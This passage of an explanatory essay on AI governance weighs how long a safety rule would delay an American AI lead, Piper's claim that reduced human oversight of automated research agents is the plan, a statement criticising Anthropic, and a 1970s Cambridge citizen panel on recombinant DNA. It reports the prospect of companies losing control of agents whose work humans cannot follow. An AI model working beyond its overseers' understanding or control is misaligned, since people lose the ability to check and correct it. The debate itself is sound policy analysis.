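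The strength of this objection depends on the size of the American lead and how much delay the rule would cause. A three-month delay would use up a quarter of a one-year lead, but all of a three-month lead. Mandatory reporting would cause hardly any delay. A lead would not by itself stop an American company from losing control of its own agents, although it could give the company time to be careful. OpenAI's blueprint recommends tighter controls on chip exports partly for safety reasons, and Lehane wants countries to agree on when development should slow or stop. An agreement would deal with the competition directly, if each country could check that the other was complying.

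### Letting the public decide

Some critics think all of this skips the most important question, whether companies should automate AI research at all. Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, argues that reduced human oversight is part of the companies' plan, not just a risk of it. The companies hope to run more agents than people have the attention to follow. People would read AI-written reports on research that even experts didn't understand, and more reports would arrive before they had finished. Piper thinks most people don't know this is the plan and would try to stop it if they did.

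OpenAI says its automated researchers will work under human supervision, so its disagreement with Piper is largely about what supervision means. If it means approving agents' reports on work nobody understands, OpenAI and Piper could be describing the same laboratory. Piper is less convincing on timing, because the essay calls this the plan for "next spring" but also quotes OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher.

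In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused the company of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause. They counted more than 1,000 signatories within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Some signatories want to slow AI down and others to speed it up, so the statement is better evidence of distrust in Anthropic than of agreement about what to do.

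Anthropic's defence is still that pausing alone would achieve little. In the two-company example, a company can race and still consistently ask for a rule that would slow everyone down. The defence is convincing only if the company actually pushes for such a rule. Anthropic's aviation-style proposal in June counts in its favour, but a draft bill it later circulated in Congress counts against it, because the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that there was an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

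OpenAI's blueprint also says that the pace of AI should be a democratic choice, not one for "any one lab, company, or special interest group". Democratic choices are usually left to elected representatives, but ordinary people have occasionally judged a line of research more directly. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, asked Harvard and MIT to hold off on riskier experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. A panel of residents, most of them not scientists, spent months questioning researchers on both sides. In January 1977 it recommended letting the work proceed with stricter safeguards than the federal guidelines required, and the council soon made those safeguards law.

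The residents reached a decision on a technical subject without simply voting to ban what frightened them. But Cambridge could only regulate laboratories inside the city, and scientists elsewhere carried on. The panel could question people who disagreed about the danger and were free to explain why, whereas a similar panel on automated AI research would need to see evidence that Anthropic has so far shown METR but kept from the public.
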